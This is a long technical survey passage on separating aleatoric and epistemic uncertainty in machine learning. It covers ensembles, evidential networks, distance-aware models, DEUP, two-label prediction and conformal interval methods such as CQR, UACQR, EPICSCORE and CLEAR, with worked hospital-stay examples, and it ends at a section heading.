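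Less disagreement between models is a problem only if their error hasn't shrunk too. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that epistemic estimates follow regular laws as models and data sets grow, and that they are usually still too large to neglect. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) argue in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that such laws describe only the part of the uncertainty that an ensemble can detect.

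Comparing losses separates the avoidable loss that shows up as disagreement between networks from the rest. Suppose the networks have an average loss of 1.00, their combined prediction has a loss of 0.95, and the best possible prediction would have a loss of 0.80. The average network then has an avoidable loss of 0.20. Combining the networks removes the 0.05 that shows up as disagreement and leaves the 0.15 that does not.

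In one study of language models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the avoidable loss that shows up as disagreement between models by 17% to 37%, and the avoidable loss that doesn't by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore made up a larger share of the avoidable loss as models grew. In the larger models, it also identified poor predictions better than a single model's entropy did. Unlike disagreement, the rest of the avoidable loss has to be calculated from an estimate of the best possible loss, which nobody knows exactly for human text.

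The design of a network can also suppress disagreement. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks for data with connections, such as road maps and molecules. These networks repeatedly mix information between neighbouring points, which makes neighbouring predictions similar. If every network matches the known traffic speed at each sensor, and predictions change slowly along the road, the networks can't differ much between sensors. For networks that fit the known points exactly, the researchers prove that

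total epistemic variance ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

Here ρ limits the average difference between predictions for neighbours, E is the smallest average difference that fits the known points, and λ is small when some places are poorly connected to those points.

The networks barely disagreed on any of the eight data sets. On the traffic data, an ensemble of five predicted speeds more accurately than a baseline that gave the same normal distribution everywhere, but it did worse on a score that also counted the stated uncertainty (2.39 against 1.37, where lower is better). A Gaussian process scored 0.98. A Bayesian version of the same kind of network scored 1.32, so smoothness alone does not explain the ensemble's poor score.

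### Attempts to restore the disagreement

Training the networks separately from the start preserves the most variety but takes a lot of computation. It takes less to train one network partway and then continue with several copies that see the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that copies that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully separate networks. By extrapolation, copies that separate for only the last tenth disagree about 82% less. Among copies that separated about five-eighths of the way through, those that then trained only small added sets of weights disagreed a quarter to half as much as those that kept training all their weights.

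The researchers also tried rewarding networks for disagreeing. This increased disagreement mainly by making each network predict worse, and the combined prediction hardly improved. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports more success training deep ensembles with a "conflictual loss". The epistemic estimate again fell with more data and rose with larger models, with no loss of accuracy or calibration. Both results can hold, because an estimate can move in the right direction and still be the wrong size.

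Kirsch tried to recover disagreement from trained image networks without retraining them. These networks normally average what they compute for each part of an image, so Kirsch treated the separate parts as an ensemble. For one family of networks, the resulting estimates were better at identifying images that the network would classify correctly, but calibration got worse. The best way to divide the image depended on the network and the measure of success.

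None of these methods reveals an error that all the networks share. *Position* recommends checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out errors also combine bias and noise, but repeated measurements at the same input can separate the two. The paper also advises treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. That is sensible for a deep ensemble with a large shared bias, but it isn't a safe general rule. By Young's theorem, an ensemble can show any amount of disagreement when the true epistemic uncertainty is zero, and the Laplace approximation overshot the paper's own reference a hundredfold.

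## Splitting uncertainty with a single model

Ensembles take a lot of computation and can miss errors that their members share, so researchers have looked for ways to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single network. Ordinary training data make this hard because they usually contain only one outcome per input, which isn't enough to tell how much of the model's error is noise. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) point out that separating the two uncertainties requires assuming some smoothness and knowing something about at least one of them beforehand. Single-network methods differ in what they add to get around this.

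### Evidential regression

An ordinary network with two outputs gives one mean and one noise variance. An evidential network instead outputs a whole distribution over possible means and noise variances. The version for numerical outcomes comes from Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*. For each input, their network outputs four numbers: γ, ν, α and β. The noise variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution, a distribution over positive numbers whose shape depends on α and β. Given σ², the true average follows a normal distribution with mean γ and variance σ²/ν. This leads to three simple formulas:

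prediction = γ

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

The aleatoric variance is the average of σ² over its distribution, and the epistemic variance is the variance of the true average. The epistemic variance equals the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the laboratory divided σ² by its number of readings. Amini and colleagues therefore interpret ν as the number of "virtual observations" behind the prediction.

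Suppose the network outputs γ = 6, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8 for a hospital patient. The predicted stay is 6 days, the aleatoric variance is 8/2 = 4, and the epistemic variance is 8/(4 × 2) = 1. The prediction is about as reliable as the average stay of four similar patients.

To train the network, Amini and colleagues use the fact that these four numbers give the outcome a Student's t distribution. It is centred on γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared scale of β(1 + ν)/(να). The loss is the negative logarithm of its density at the observed outcome, plus a penalty:

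λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α)

The penalty increases the loss when a large error is combined with a lot of evidence. The engineer chooses the penalty's weight, λ. Amini and colleagues report that the network is overconfident if λ is zero and overstates its uncertainty if λ is too high.

On nine standard data sets, their network had the best or joint-best average log density compared with dropout and an ensemble of five. On most of them, it made predictions in about a quarter of the time the ensemble took. But log density measures only how well the total prediction fits the outcomes, so this result doesn't test how well the network separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

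### The same prediction with a different split

The t distribution depends on β and ν only through c = β(1 + 1/ν). In the hospital example, c is 10, and many other pairs of β and ν give the same value. α is 3 throughout the table.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9.9 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

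Every row gives the same distribution for the outcome, with a 95% prediction interval of 6 ± 4.5 days. All four rows fit any set of outcomes equally well, so no amount of ordinary training data can favour one over another. Meinert and colleagues showed this for Amini's method. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues proved that evidential classifiers trained on their average prediction have the same problem.

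The penalty is always lower further down the table because it contains ν and not β. This difference is unrelated to the noise. If training kept moving down the table to reduce the penalty, ν would approach zero and the network would attribute all the uncertainty to ignorance, however much data it had.

In practice, training stops earlier, and the results often look sensible. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues repeated one of Amini's experiments 50 times. The data were 1,000 points along the curve x³, for inputs from −4 to 4, with a noise standard deviation of 3. As Amini had found, the epistemic estimate was high outside that range. They traced this to the speed of training. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν ends up smaller where the network was slower to fit the curve.

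Slow fitting may be a sign of scarce data, but large noise also produces large errors, so the epistemic estimate can include some aleatoric uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate was wrong too, peaking at a standard deviation of about 0.7 when the true value was 3 everywhere. The scale of the t distribution was close to 3, so Meinert and colleagues suggest using it as the noise estimate and 1/√ν as a relative measure of epistemic uncertainty. They call the method a heuristic whose epistemic values can rank inputs but aren't reliable as absolute amounts.

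Other researchers have tried to make evidential training more stable. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the network stops learning from examples in regions where it predicts high uncertainty, because the corrections to the network shrink to zero there. The paper adds a term to the loss to prevent this. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) also aims to make the network learn from every training example. Better training improves the fit, but it does not show which row of the table is right.

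### Evidential classification

For categories, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each one. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities. If the network outputs evidence of 8 for a tumour and 0 for no tumour, the parameters are 9 and 1, and the predicted probability of a tumour is 9/10. If both amounts are 0, the prediction is 50% and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, as for the completely unknown coin.

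A common measure of epistemic uncertainty here is the number of categories divided by the sum of the parameters, which is 2/10 = 0.2 for the first scan and 1 for the second.

The difficulty is to train the network to give the right amount of evidence. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examine methods that average the loss over the predicted distribution. Suppose this distribution gives the probability p a mean of m and a variance of v, and the loss is the squared error. For an outcome y of 1 or 0,

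average of (p − y)² = (m − y)² + v

The loss is lowest when v is zero, whatever the outcome. For a coin that landed heads in seven of ten flips, the best distribution puts all its weight on 0.7. It would do the same after 700 heads in 1,000 flips, even though that is a hundred times as much evidence.

Bengs and colleagues explain that a network can learn a coin's probability of heads from the outcomes of flips, because those outcomes are drawn with that probability. It can't learn a distribution over probabilities the same way, because a given coin has only one true probability and so there are no draws from that distribution to train on. Learning the distribution therefore requires a prior, which affects the network's estimate of its uncertainty.

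Most evidential classifiers include a penalty that pulls the distribution towards a flat one. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a penalty that pushes the evidence towards zero for misclassified examples and is phased in during the first half of training. A penalty keeps v from falling to zero, but its strength, λ, then determines how large v is.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what several of these methods learn if the network is flexible and has unlimited data. Each Dirichlet parameter becomes

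1 + (true probability of the category) / λ

For a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads and λ = 0.1, the parameters are 8 and 4. Bayesian inference from a flat prior would give the same distribution after ten flips with seven heads. With λ = 0.01, the parameters are 71 and 31, which match a hundred flips with seventy heads. The network was trained on unlimited data in both cases, yet its epistemic variance falls from 0.017 to 0.002 because the engineer changed λ.

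Shen and colleagues also trained evidential classifiers on growing sets of real images. Accuracy improved, but the epistemic estimates stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimates changed with λ, although the noise in the data was the same. Shen and colleagues say that the proofs by Bengs and colleagues contain a mistake about the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point, but their own theorem supports the criticism Bengs and colleagues made.

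Jürgens and colleagues trained an ordinary network on each of 100 artificial training sets and used the spread of the networks' predictions as a reference for epistemic uncertainty. Evidential networks of the same design gave clearly different spreads at every penalty strength tested. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget", because its strength, λ, fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples and training only determines how that total is distributed. Without the penalty, one group of methods gave very different answers when trained again on the same data from another random start.

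### Replies to the critics

Defenders of evidential networks have mostly responded by making weaker claims about them. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the training as a form of Bayesian inference in which the network supplies the observation counts. They say the network estimates "distributional uncertainty", which is uncertainty about the probabilities once the network's weights are fixed. The estimate excludes uncertainty about the weights themselves, and they accept that it doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data.

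*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, accepts the criticism and uses the method as a heuristic. Training rewards the network for spreading its confidence over several explanations that fit the clicks about equally well, and stops early, before the distribution can collapse to a point.

A heuristic can be enough for ranking inputs. Jürgens and colleagues think this explains why evidential networks often do well at recognising unfamiliar images, which only requires giving unfamiliar images higher values than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues found that recognition improved as they lowered λ, which they take as evidence that the networks detect unfamiliar inputs rather than measure uncertainty. A hospital could use such a detector to decide which patients to refer to a specialist, but not to work out how much more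 data it needs.

Correcting the size of the epistemic estimate requires information from outside the single model. Shen and colleagues train several networks on different subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In their tests, this network recognised unfamiliar images better than the usual evidential methods did, and its epistemic estimate behaved correctly. Prediction still takes one pass, but training again requires several networks.

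Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, fills the gap with a measurement. In the hospital example, ordinary training determines that α = 3 and c = 10, and therefore that the total variance is c/(α − 1) = 5. If repeated measurements showed that the noise variance is 4, the remaining two numbers would follow:

β = (3 − 1) × 4 = 8

ν = 4 / (5 − 4) = 4

These are the values in the second row of the table, and no other row fits.

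Wang tested the idea on simulated CT scans. A network first learned to reconstruct clean images from noisy scans. Wang then froze the network, simulated 32 noisy scans of each object at each of five radiation doses, and measured how much the reconstruction varied at every pixel. A small addition to the network learned to predict this variance from one scan. On 30 new objects, its predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.95 with reference values from 400 repeated scans, depending on the dose. The predicted variances were less accurate in size than in ranking, and the experiment had no true values for checking the epistemic part.

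The repeated scans measure how much scanner noise changes the reconstruction, which depends partly on the network. With the same scanner, a network that smooths its images more would produce reconstructions that vary less, so the calculation would assign more of the total to epistemic uncertainty.

### Distance from the training data

Another group of methods assumes that a network's epistemic uncertainty is higher for inputs far from its training data. A Gaussian process behaves this way automatically. In the earlier example, its epistemic variance was 0.2 at an observed input and 1 far away. But distance between raw inputs such as photographs is a poor measure of similarity, since moving a cat slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels. Distance-aware networks therefore measure distance between features, the numbers a network computes just before its last layer.

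Ordinary training can make these distances misleading because it may discard differences that don't help predict the training outcomes. A network that tells cats from dogs by the shape of their ears could give a fox nearly the same features as a dog. A Gaussian process applied to these features would then assign the fox the epistemic variance of an already observed input, 0.2 instead of 1. Researchers call this feature collapse. Changing the last layer can't fix it, because the features no longer contain the information that distinguished the fox.

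Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can change distances. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and the spectral norm of that matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. Dividing the weights by this norm and then multiplying them by a chosen constant c makes that largest factor equal to c.

On its own, this prevents stretching but not collapse. To prevent collapse, the network also needs residual blocks, which add their input back to their output. If h is the input to a block and g the trained part, the output is h + g(h). When g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, with c below 1, any two inputs h and h′ satisfy

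(1 − c) · ‖h − h′‖ ≤ ‖(h + g(h)) − (h′ + g(h′))‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖h − h′‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. At worst, g moves the two points towards each other by c times their distance, which leaves the fraction 1 − c. With c = 0.5, one block can shrink a distance by half at most, and four blocks can shrink it to a sixteenth at most. The guarantee doesn't extend to layers with fewer outputs than inputs, which have to discard something.

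SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, combines such a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. The variance of that process is its epistemic estimate, and a version called SNGP-Het also estimates uneven noise. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps an ordinary last layer. After training, it fits a normal distribution to the features of each category and treats a low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Its aleatoric estimate is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which makes sense only for inputs with a high density, since the probabilities for an unfamiliar input may be wrong. Density and entropy also have different units, so DDU's two estimates don't add up to a total.

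Both methods need only one network and one pass. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU and similar methods highly for recognising unfamiliar inputs with little computation.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested what spectral normalization contributes. They took real inputs from 13 data sets and generated the outcomes themselves, so they could calculate the true uncertainties. They then added spectral normalization to eight existing neural-network methods. As a control, they tried strong weight decay, which penalises large weights but is not designed to preserve distances.

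Spectral normalization raised the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that estimate it from a single network's features. Weight decay gave at most half that gain. Ensembles and dropout did not improve, as expected, because they rely on disagreement between predictions. For two of the four methods, the gain grew with the number of layers, because deep networks without spectral normalization preserved the distances between inputs worst.

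A second experiment by Wizgall and colleagues shows how distance-based estimates can fail. They trained models on white wines and checked whether the epistemic estimates were higher for red wines. For a randomly chosen red and white wine, SNGP-Het gave the red one the higher value 98% of the time. When they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the red wines still had unusual combinations of properties, but SNGP-Het ranked the red one higher only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. An ensemble did so 67% of the time.

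Measuring distance also doesn't detect errors close to the data. If a hospital fits a straight line to a curved relationship, patients of a typical age have many neighbours in the records, so their estimated epistemic uncertainty is low even where the line is systematically wrong.

### Predicting the error and subtracting the noise

Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, or DEUP, can detect such errors. Jain, Lahlou and colleagues proposed it in 2021. They train a second model to predict the squared error of the first, using cases that the first model has not trained on. Subtracting an estimate of the noise variance leaves the epistemic part:

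epistemic estimate = predicted squared error − noise variance

In the earlier example of a shared error, the five networks' average prediction was three days too low and the noise variance was 4. Their disagreement gave an epistemic variance of 0.4. With enough held-out patients, the second model would learn to predict an expected squared error of 13. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 9, the square of the three-day error. DEUP's estimate therefore includes bias, which comparing models leaves out.

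The result depends on an accurate noise estimate. If the hospital took the estimate from the ensemble's variance outputs, it would subtract 13.4 and get −0.4, because those outputs already include the bias as noise. The estimate has to come from another source, such as repeated measurements or a simulator known to have no noise.

The second model also needs many held-out cases, because individual squared errors vary a lot. With 50 similar patients and normally distributed noise, the standard error of their average squared error is about 1.9 in this example, which is small enough to detect an excess of 9. If the predictions were only one day too low, the excess and the standard error would both be about 1, so the hospital could easily miss the problem. With only four patients over ninety, the method would be close to useless unless the second model could learn from other patients.

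Wizgall and colleagues raise a more basic objection to defining epistemic uncertainty as actual error. A model may be right by chance about patients it has no data on. Its excess error is then zero, although nobody could have known that the prediction was right. DEUP tries to estimate this excess error, so even a perfect version would estimate zero epistemic uncertainty for those patients. In their tests, where the main standard also counted what the data leave undetermined, DEUP was one of the two methods with the worst epistemic estimates.

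### Two outcomes for the same input

A model can learn to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty from data that has two independent outcomes for each input. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson et al., 2024) proposes training a model to predict these pairs. The model predicts the first outcome, then receives it and predicts the second. Seeing the first outcome shouldn't change the second prediction if the model's probabilities are already correct, so a change means the model was missing something about the input.

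Suppose a model can't distinguish two types of scan. Doctors diagnose a tumour in the first type with a probability of 0.9 and in the second with a probability of 0.1, and both types are equally common. Trained on one diagnosis per scan, the model predicts 50% for all of them. Now two doctors judge each scan independently. Both diagnose a tumour in (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% of scans. If every scan really had a 50% probability, the figure would be 25%. The same formula that distinguished the two coins gives

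epistemic variance = P(both say tumour) − P(one says tumour)² = 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16

aleatoric variance = ½ · P(the doctors disagree) = ½ × 0.18 = 0.09

These are the correct values, although the model can't tell the two types of scan apart.

The calculation relies on the two outcomes being independent for a given scan. If the second doctor reads the first one's report, the two will agree too often. The model would then count some of the noise as epistemic uncertainty.

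Johnson and colleagues proved that if a model's predicted pairs match real pairs on average, it also estimates its own epistemic uncertainty correctly, on average over inputs with the same prediction. Ahdritz and colleagues extended this idea in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Their model predicts a distribution over probabilities, such as equal weight on 0.9 and 0.1. It is higher-order calibrated if, among the scans that receive this prediction, half have a true probability of 0.9 and half have a true probability of 0.1. The model's aleatoric estimate then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those scans, whether measured by variance or entropy.

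Two labels per scan are enough to check the variance, but not the entropy. Another group could have a tumour probability of 0 for 32% of scans, 0.5 for 36% and 1 for 32%. Pairs of diagnoses would look the same as before, with both finding a tumour in 41% of scans. But the average entropy would be 0.36 bits, compared with 0.47 in the first group.

Three diagnoses per scan don't distinguish the groups either, because both are symmetric around 0.5. With four diagnoses, all the doctors diagnose a tumour in 32.8% of scans in the first group and 34.3% in the second. Detecting this difference reliably would take several thousand scans. More labels per input bring a model closer to full higher-order calibration, but they cost more to collect.

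A hospital with a budget of 20,000 labels could label 20,000 scans once or 10,000 scans twice. It could also train an ordinary model on single labels and pay for repeat labels only on a held-out set, to correct the model's estimates. CIFAR-10H, a public data set, has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Wang's method used 16,000 simulated scans to measure the noise, but no hospital could scan a real patient 32 times just to measure noise, because each CT scan adds radiation.

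The guarantee holds only on average, over inputs similar to those with repeated labels. It does not cover a new kind of scan, and the estimate for a single scan can be far off.

### What each method adds to the data

The table compares the four methods by the information they use beyond one outcome per input.

| Method | Extra information | What the epistemic estimate reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | None, only a penalty whose strength the engineer chooses | A ranking of inputs, with no reliable size |
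| Distance-aware network | An assumption that distant inputs are unfamiliar | Lack of similar training examples |
| DEUP | Errors on held-out cases and a separate noise estimate | Actual error, including bias |
| Pair prediction | A second independent outcome for each input | Differences between inputs that the model treats alike |

Repeated outcomes supply the noise estimate that DEUP needs, and Wang uses them to fix the size of an evidential network's epistemic estimate. But they don't replace a measure of distance, because repeats at familiar inputs give little information about unfamiliar ones.

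The woman of ninety-three is a difficult case for all four methods. The hospital can't observe her stay twice, and it has only four comparable patients to check its errors against. A distance-aware network could at least flag her as unlike most patients in the records, but the number of days of uncertainty this adds would still depend on the network's built-in assumption about how quickly length of stay can change with age.

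## Prediction intervals that report the two parts separately

A hospital planning its beds needs prediction intervals that contain the actual length of stay at the stated rate. None of the single-network methods guarantees this. Conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's intervals using held-out cases, guarantees it on average, but its standard versions give a single width that combines both kinds of uncertainty. Since 2023, several groups have tried to keep the guarantee while estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately.

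### Learning the ends of the range

Quantile regression predicts the ends of an interval directly, without assuming a bell curve. The 95% quantile is the value that 95% of outcomes fall below. For a 90% interval, a model learns the 5% and 95% quantiles for each input.

The training loss for this is called the pinball loss. If q is the predicted quantile, y the outcome and p the share that should fall below q, the loss is

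p · (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − p) · (q − y) if y is below q

For the 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 for a stay one day longer than the prediction q and 0.05 for a stay one day shorter. Raising q slightly therefore lowers the loss by 0.95 times the increase for every patient whose stay is longer than q, and raises it by 0.05 times the increase for every patient whose stay is shorter. These changes cancel when 5% of patients stay longer than q, because 0.95 × 5 = 0.05 × 95.

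The interval can be wider for complicated patients than for routine ones, and it can be lopsided, as the distribution of hospital stays is. But the balance holds only for the training data, which a flexible model can fit too closely. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) found that intervals from neural networks can contain far fewer new outcomes than intended.

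### Calibrating on held-out patients

Split conformal prediction corrects this with cases that the model has not trained on. Suppose the hospital trains an ordinary model on most of its records and sets aside 19 patients. The model's errors for them, in days and sorted by size, are

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.7, 3.0, 3.4, 5.1

For a 90% interval, the hospital multiplies 0.9 by 20 (the 19 errors plus one) to get 18, and takes the 18th error in the list, which is 3.4 days. If the product weren't a whole number, the hospital would round it up. Each new patient's interval is the model's prediction plus or minus 3.4 days, so a prediction of 6 days gives a range of 2.6 to 9.4 days.

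The proof's only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new patient and the 19 others were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 errors. It is at most 3.4 days if its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. The noise doesn't have to be normal, and the model doesn't have to be good. A poor model has large errors on the held-out patients, so its intervals are wide but still have the right coverage.

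### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as patients. If the 19 held-out patients happen to be easy to predict, all later intervals will be too narrow. For 95% of calibration sets of this size, the hospital's actual coverage is between about 74% and 99%. With 1,000 calibration patients, the range is about 88% to 92%.

The guarantee also applies only to marginal coverage (the average over all inputs), not to conditional coverage (at each input). *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Rossellini, Barber and Willett, 2023) cites proofs that when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee useful conditional coverage for every possible distribution. Without further assumptions, data from other inputs can't rule out extreme outcomes at an input nobody has observed, so only an infinitely wide interval would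 guarantee coverage there.

The hospital could calibrate separately for patients over ninety, but it has only four of them. A 90% interval would need the fifth-smallest calibration error, because 0.9 × 5 is 4.5, which rounds up to 5. With only four errors, the interval would have to be infinite. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration patients.

The exchangeability assumption fails for patients unlike any in the calibration set. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) cautions that conformal intervals do not control what happens when a model extrapolates beyond its calibration data.

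Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, work out how each kind of uncertainty enters the calibration. Each held-out error has the size

| noise + model error |

and the threshold of 3.4 days comes from a mixture of such errors from all inputs. It therefore reflects both sources for the hospital as a whole, but can't show which one matters for a particular patient.

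If the noise and the model error are the same at every input, the interval at least has the right total width for every patient. If only the noise varies, Sale and colleagues suggest dividing each error by an estimate of the local noise before calibrating, then multiplying the threshold by that estimate for each new patient. This is exact only if the constant model error is zero, because a one-day model error matters more where the noise is one day than where it is four. If both sources vary, the method also needs an estimate of the model error at each input.

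### Why conformalized quantile regression follows the noise

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) applies the calibration step to quantile predictions. For each held-out patient, it computes the score

max(lower end − y, y − upper end)

If the predicted range is two to seven days, a patient who stays nine days has a score of 2, and one who stays six has a score of −1. CQR takes the score at the same rank as before and moves both ends of every interval outwards by that amount. If the score is negative, the intervals shrink.

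In a simulation by Romano and colleagues where the noise varied across inputs, ordinary split conformal prediction gave every input an interval 2.91 wide. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) reduced the average width to 1.99, and both methods' intervals contained about 91% of outcomes.

The estimated quantiles describe how much outcomes vary, which is aleatoric uncertainty, but not how far off the estimates themselves might be. For patients over ninety, the hospital would have to estimate the 5% and 95% quantiles from four stays. Even the range from the shortest of these stays to the longest would contain the next one only 60% of the time, because the next stay is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth in length among the five, and it falls outside the range if it ranks first or last. CQR would widen this range by the same amount as everyone else's, and that amount depends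 almost entirely on younger patients.

An earlier variant, CQR-r, widens each interval in proportion to its original width. Rossellini and colleagues object that this uses the wrong uncertainty, since the width already reflects the noise. In their example, medical studies rarely include a group whose outcomes vary little. CQR-r would widen this group's intervals the least, even though its quantiles are the least certain.

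### Widening where the quantiles are uncertain

Rossellini and colleagues therefore base the adjustment on epistemic uncertainty. Their method, uncertainty-aware CQR or UACQR, trains several quantile models, for example on bootstrap samples, and compares their predictions. One version, UACQR-S, extends each end of the interval by

t × standard deviation of the models' predictions for that end

and chooses t on held-out data. If t is 2 and the predictions for the upper end have a standard deviation of 0.2 days at age seventy and 1.5 days at ninety-three, that end moves up by 0.4 days for the younger patient and by 3 days for the older one. The other version, UACQR-P, sorts the models' predictions for each end and uses calibration to decide how extreme a prediction to take. Both keep the guarantee of marginal coverage.

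The researchers tested UACQR on a curve that oscillates rapidly near x = 0, where there is little noise and little data, and is smooth and noisy near x = 1. All methods reached 90% coverage on average over 150 trials with 100 observations each. CQR and CQR-r had coverage far below 90% near 0, but their intervals were too wide elsewhere, which raised the average. Both UACQR versions had close to 90% coverage throughout.

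The results on real data are less consistent. Researchers often compare intervals by the interval score, which for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Lower scores are better. UACQR-P had the best average score on seven of nine data sets in the original tests, which used random forests. In later tests by the developers of a competing method, EPICSCORE, it scored worse than plain CQR on all 13 data sets, including house prices and concrete strength, where it had done better in the original tests. The later tests used boosted trees, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the underlying model. UACQR-S did better than CQR on nine of the 13.

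Rossellini and colleagues also caution that their method suits models with high variance and low bias, because it estimates epistemic uncertainty from variance and so misses errors that all the quantile models share.

*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) introduces EPICSCORE, a method that can start from any conformal score. It divides the calibration data into two parts. It fits a Bayesian model to the first part to predict a distribution of scores for each input, then uses the second to find which percentile of these distributions gives the required coverage.

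Suppose the model predicts that CQR scores are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of one day for a seventy-year-old patient and two days for a ninety-three-year-old, because it was trained on few cases at that age. If calibration selects the 90th percentile, it widens the interval at each end by 1.3 days for the younger patient and 2.6 days for the older one.

In an example with almost no training data between x = 7 and x = 8, standard conformal intervals stayed narrow across the gap, while EPICSCORE's widened. Starting from quantile regression, the EPICSCORE version built on a neural network with dropout was among the best methods on 12 of 13 real data sets. But a wide distribution of scores can mean either that the scores vary a lot at that input or that the model has seen few scores there. EPICSCORE averages over both possibilities, so it adapts the interval without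 reporting the cause.

### CLEAR: a weight for each part

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, estimate the two parts separately and give each its own weight. Their interval for an input x is

f(x) ± (γ₁ · aleatoric(x) + γ₂ · epistemic(x))

where f(x) is the prediction. In the main version, the epistemic estimate comes from refitting one model on 100 bootstrap samples and measuring how far the predictions spread around their median. The aleatoric estimate comes from quantile regression on the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and f(x). Each part can extend further on one side than on the other.

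Earlier methods fix at least one of the weights. Deep ensembles normally add the two parts without reweighting them, and UACQR in effect adjusts only the epistemic part. If an ensemble overestimates noise and underestimates epistemic uncertainty, neither approach can correct both errors. For categorical outcomes, *JUCAL* uses two settings for the same reason.

CLEAR chooses its weights through their ratio, λ = γ₂/γ₁. It tries about 4,000 values of λ from 0 to 100, and for each one finds the smallest γ₁ that gives the required coverage on held-out data. It then keeps the λ with the lowest average pinball loss for the two ends of the interval. This loss ranks intervals in the same order as the interval score.

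Suppose the noise estimate is 3 days for all patients, and the epistemic estimate is 1 day at age seventy and 4 days at ninety-three. With γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.5, the interval is ±3.5 days for the younger patient and ±5 days for the older one. The epistemic part accounts for 14% of the width at seventy and 40% at ninety-three.

The default version uses the same held-out data to choose λ and γ₁, so it has no exact guarantee of marginal coverage. Azizi and colleagues restore the guarantee in a variant that uses separate data for each, but they recommend the default because it leaves more data for both steps. In their tests, the default's coverage was close to the target.

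The CLEAR paper compares the method with its two components on 17 real data sets, using 95% intervals. At the same coverage, intervals from CQR with bootstrapping were on average 28.3% wider than CLEAR's, and those from the calibrated ensemble were 17.5% wider. When the researchers fitted CQR to the residuals, as CLEAR does, its intervals were only 3% wider. Most of the advantage over ordinary CQR therefore came from estimating the noise better, not from the epistemic part.

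Comparing intervals by average width can also favor the wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, outcomes are spread evenly from −1 to 1 for half the inputs and from −2 to 2 for the other half. Intervals with 90% coverage in each half have an average width of 2.7. Intervals that cover all outcomes in the first half and 80% in the second also have 90% coverage overall, but their average width is 2.6. Pinball loss avoids this problem in the long run because its average is lowest at the true quantiles. By that measure, CQR on residuals was 9.4% worse than CLEAR, the ensemble was 15.8% worse, and ordinary CQR was 34.4% worse. The 9.4% is the fairest estimate of what the second part and its weight contribute.

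In a simulation with a constant noise level, CQR on residuals covered too few outcomes where data were sparse. The ensemble's intervals were slightly too narrow where data were plentiful and much too wide far from the data. CLEAR stayed close to the target throughout.

### Reading CLEAR's ratio

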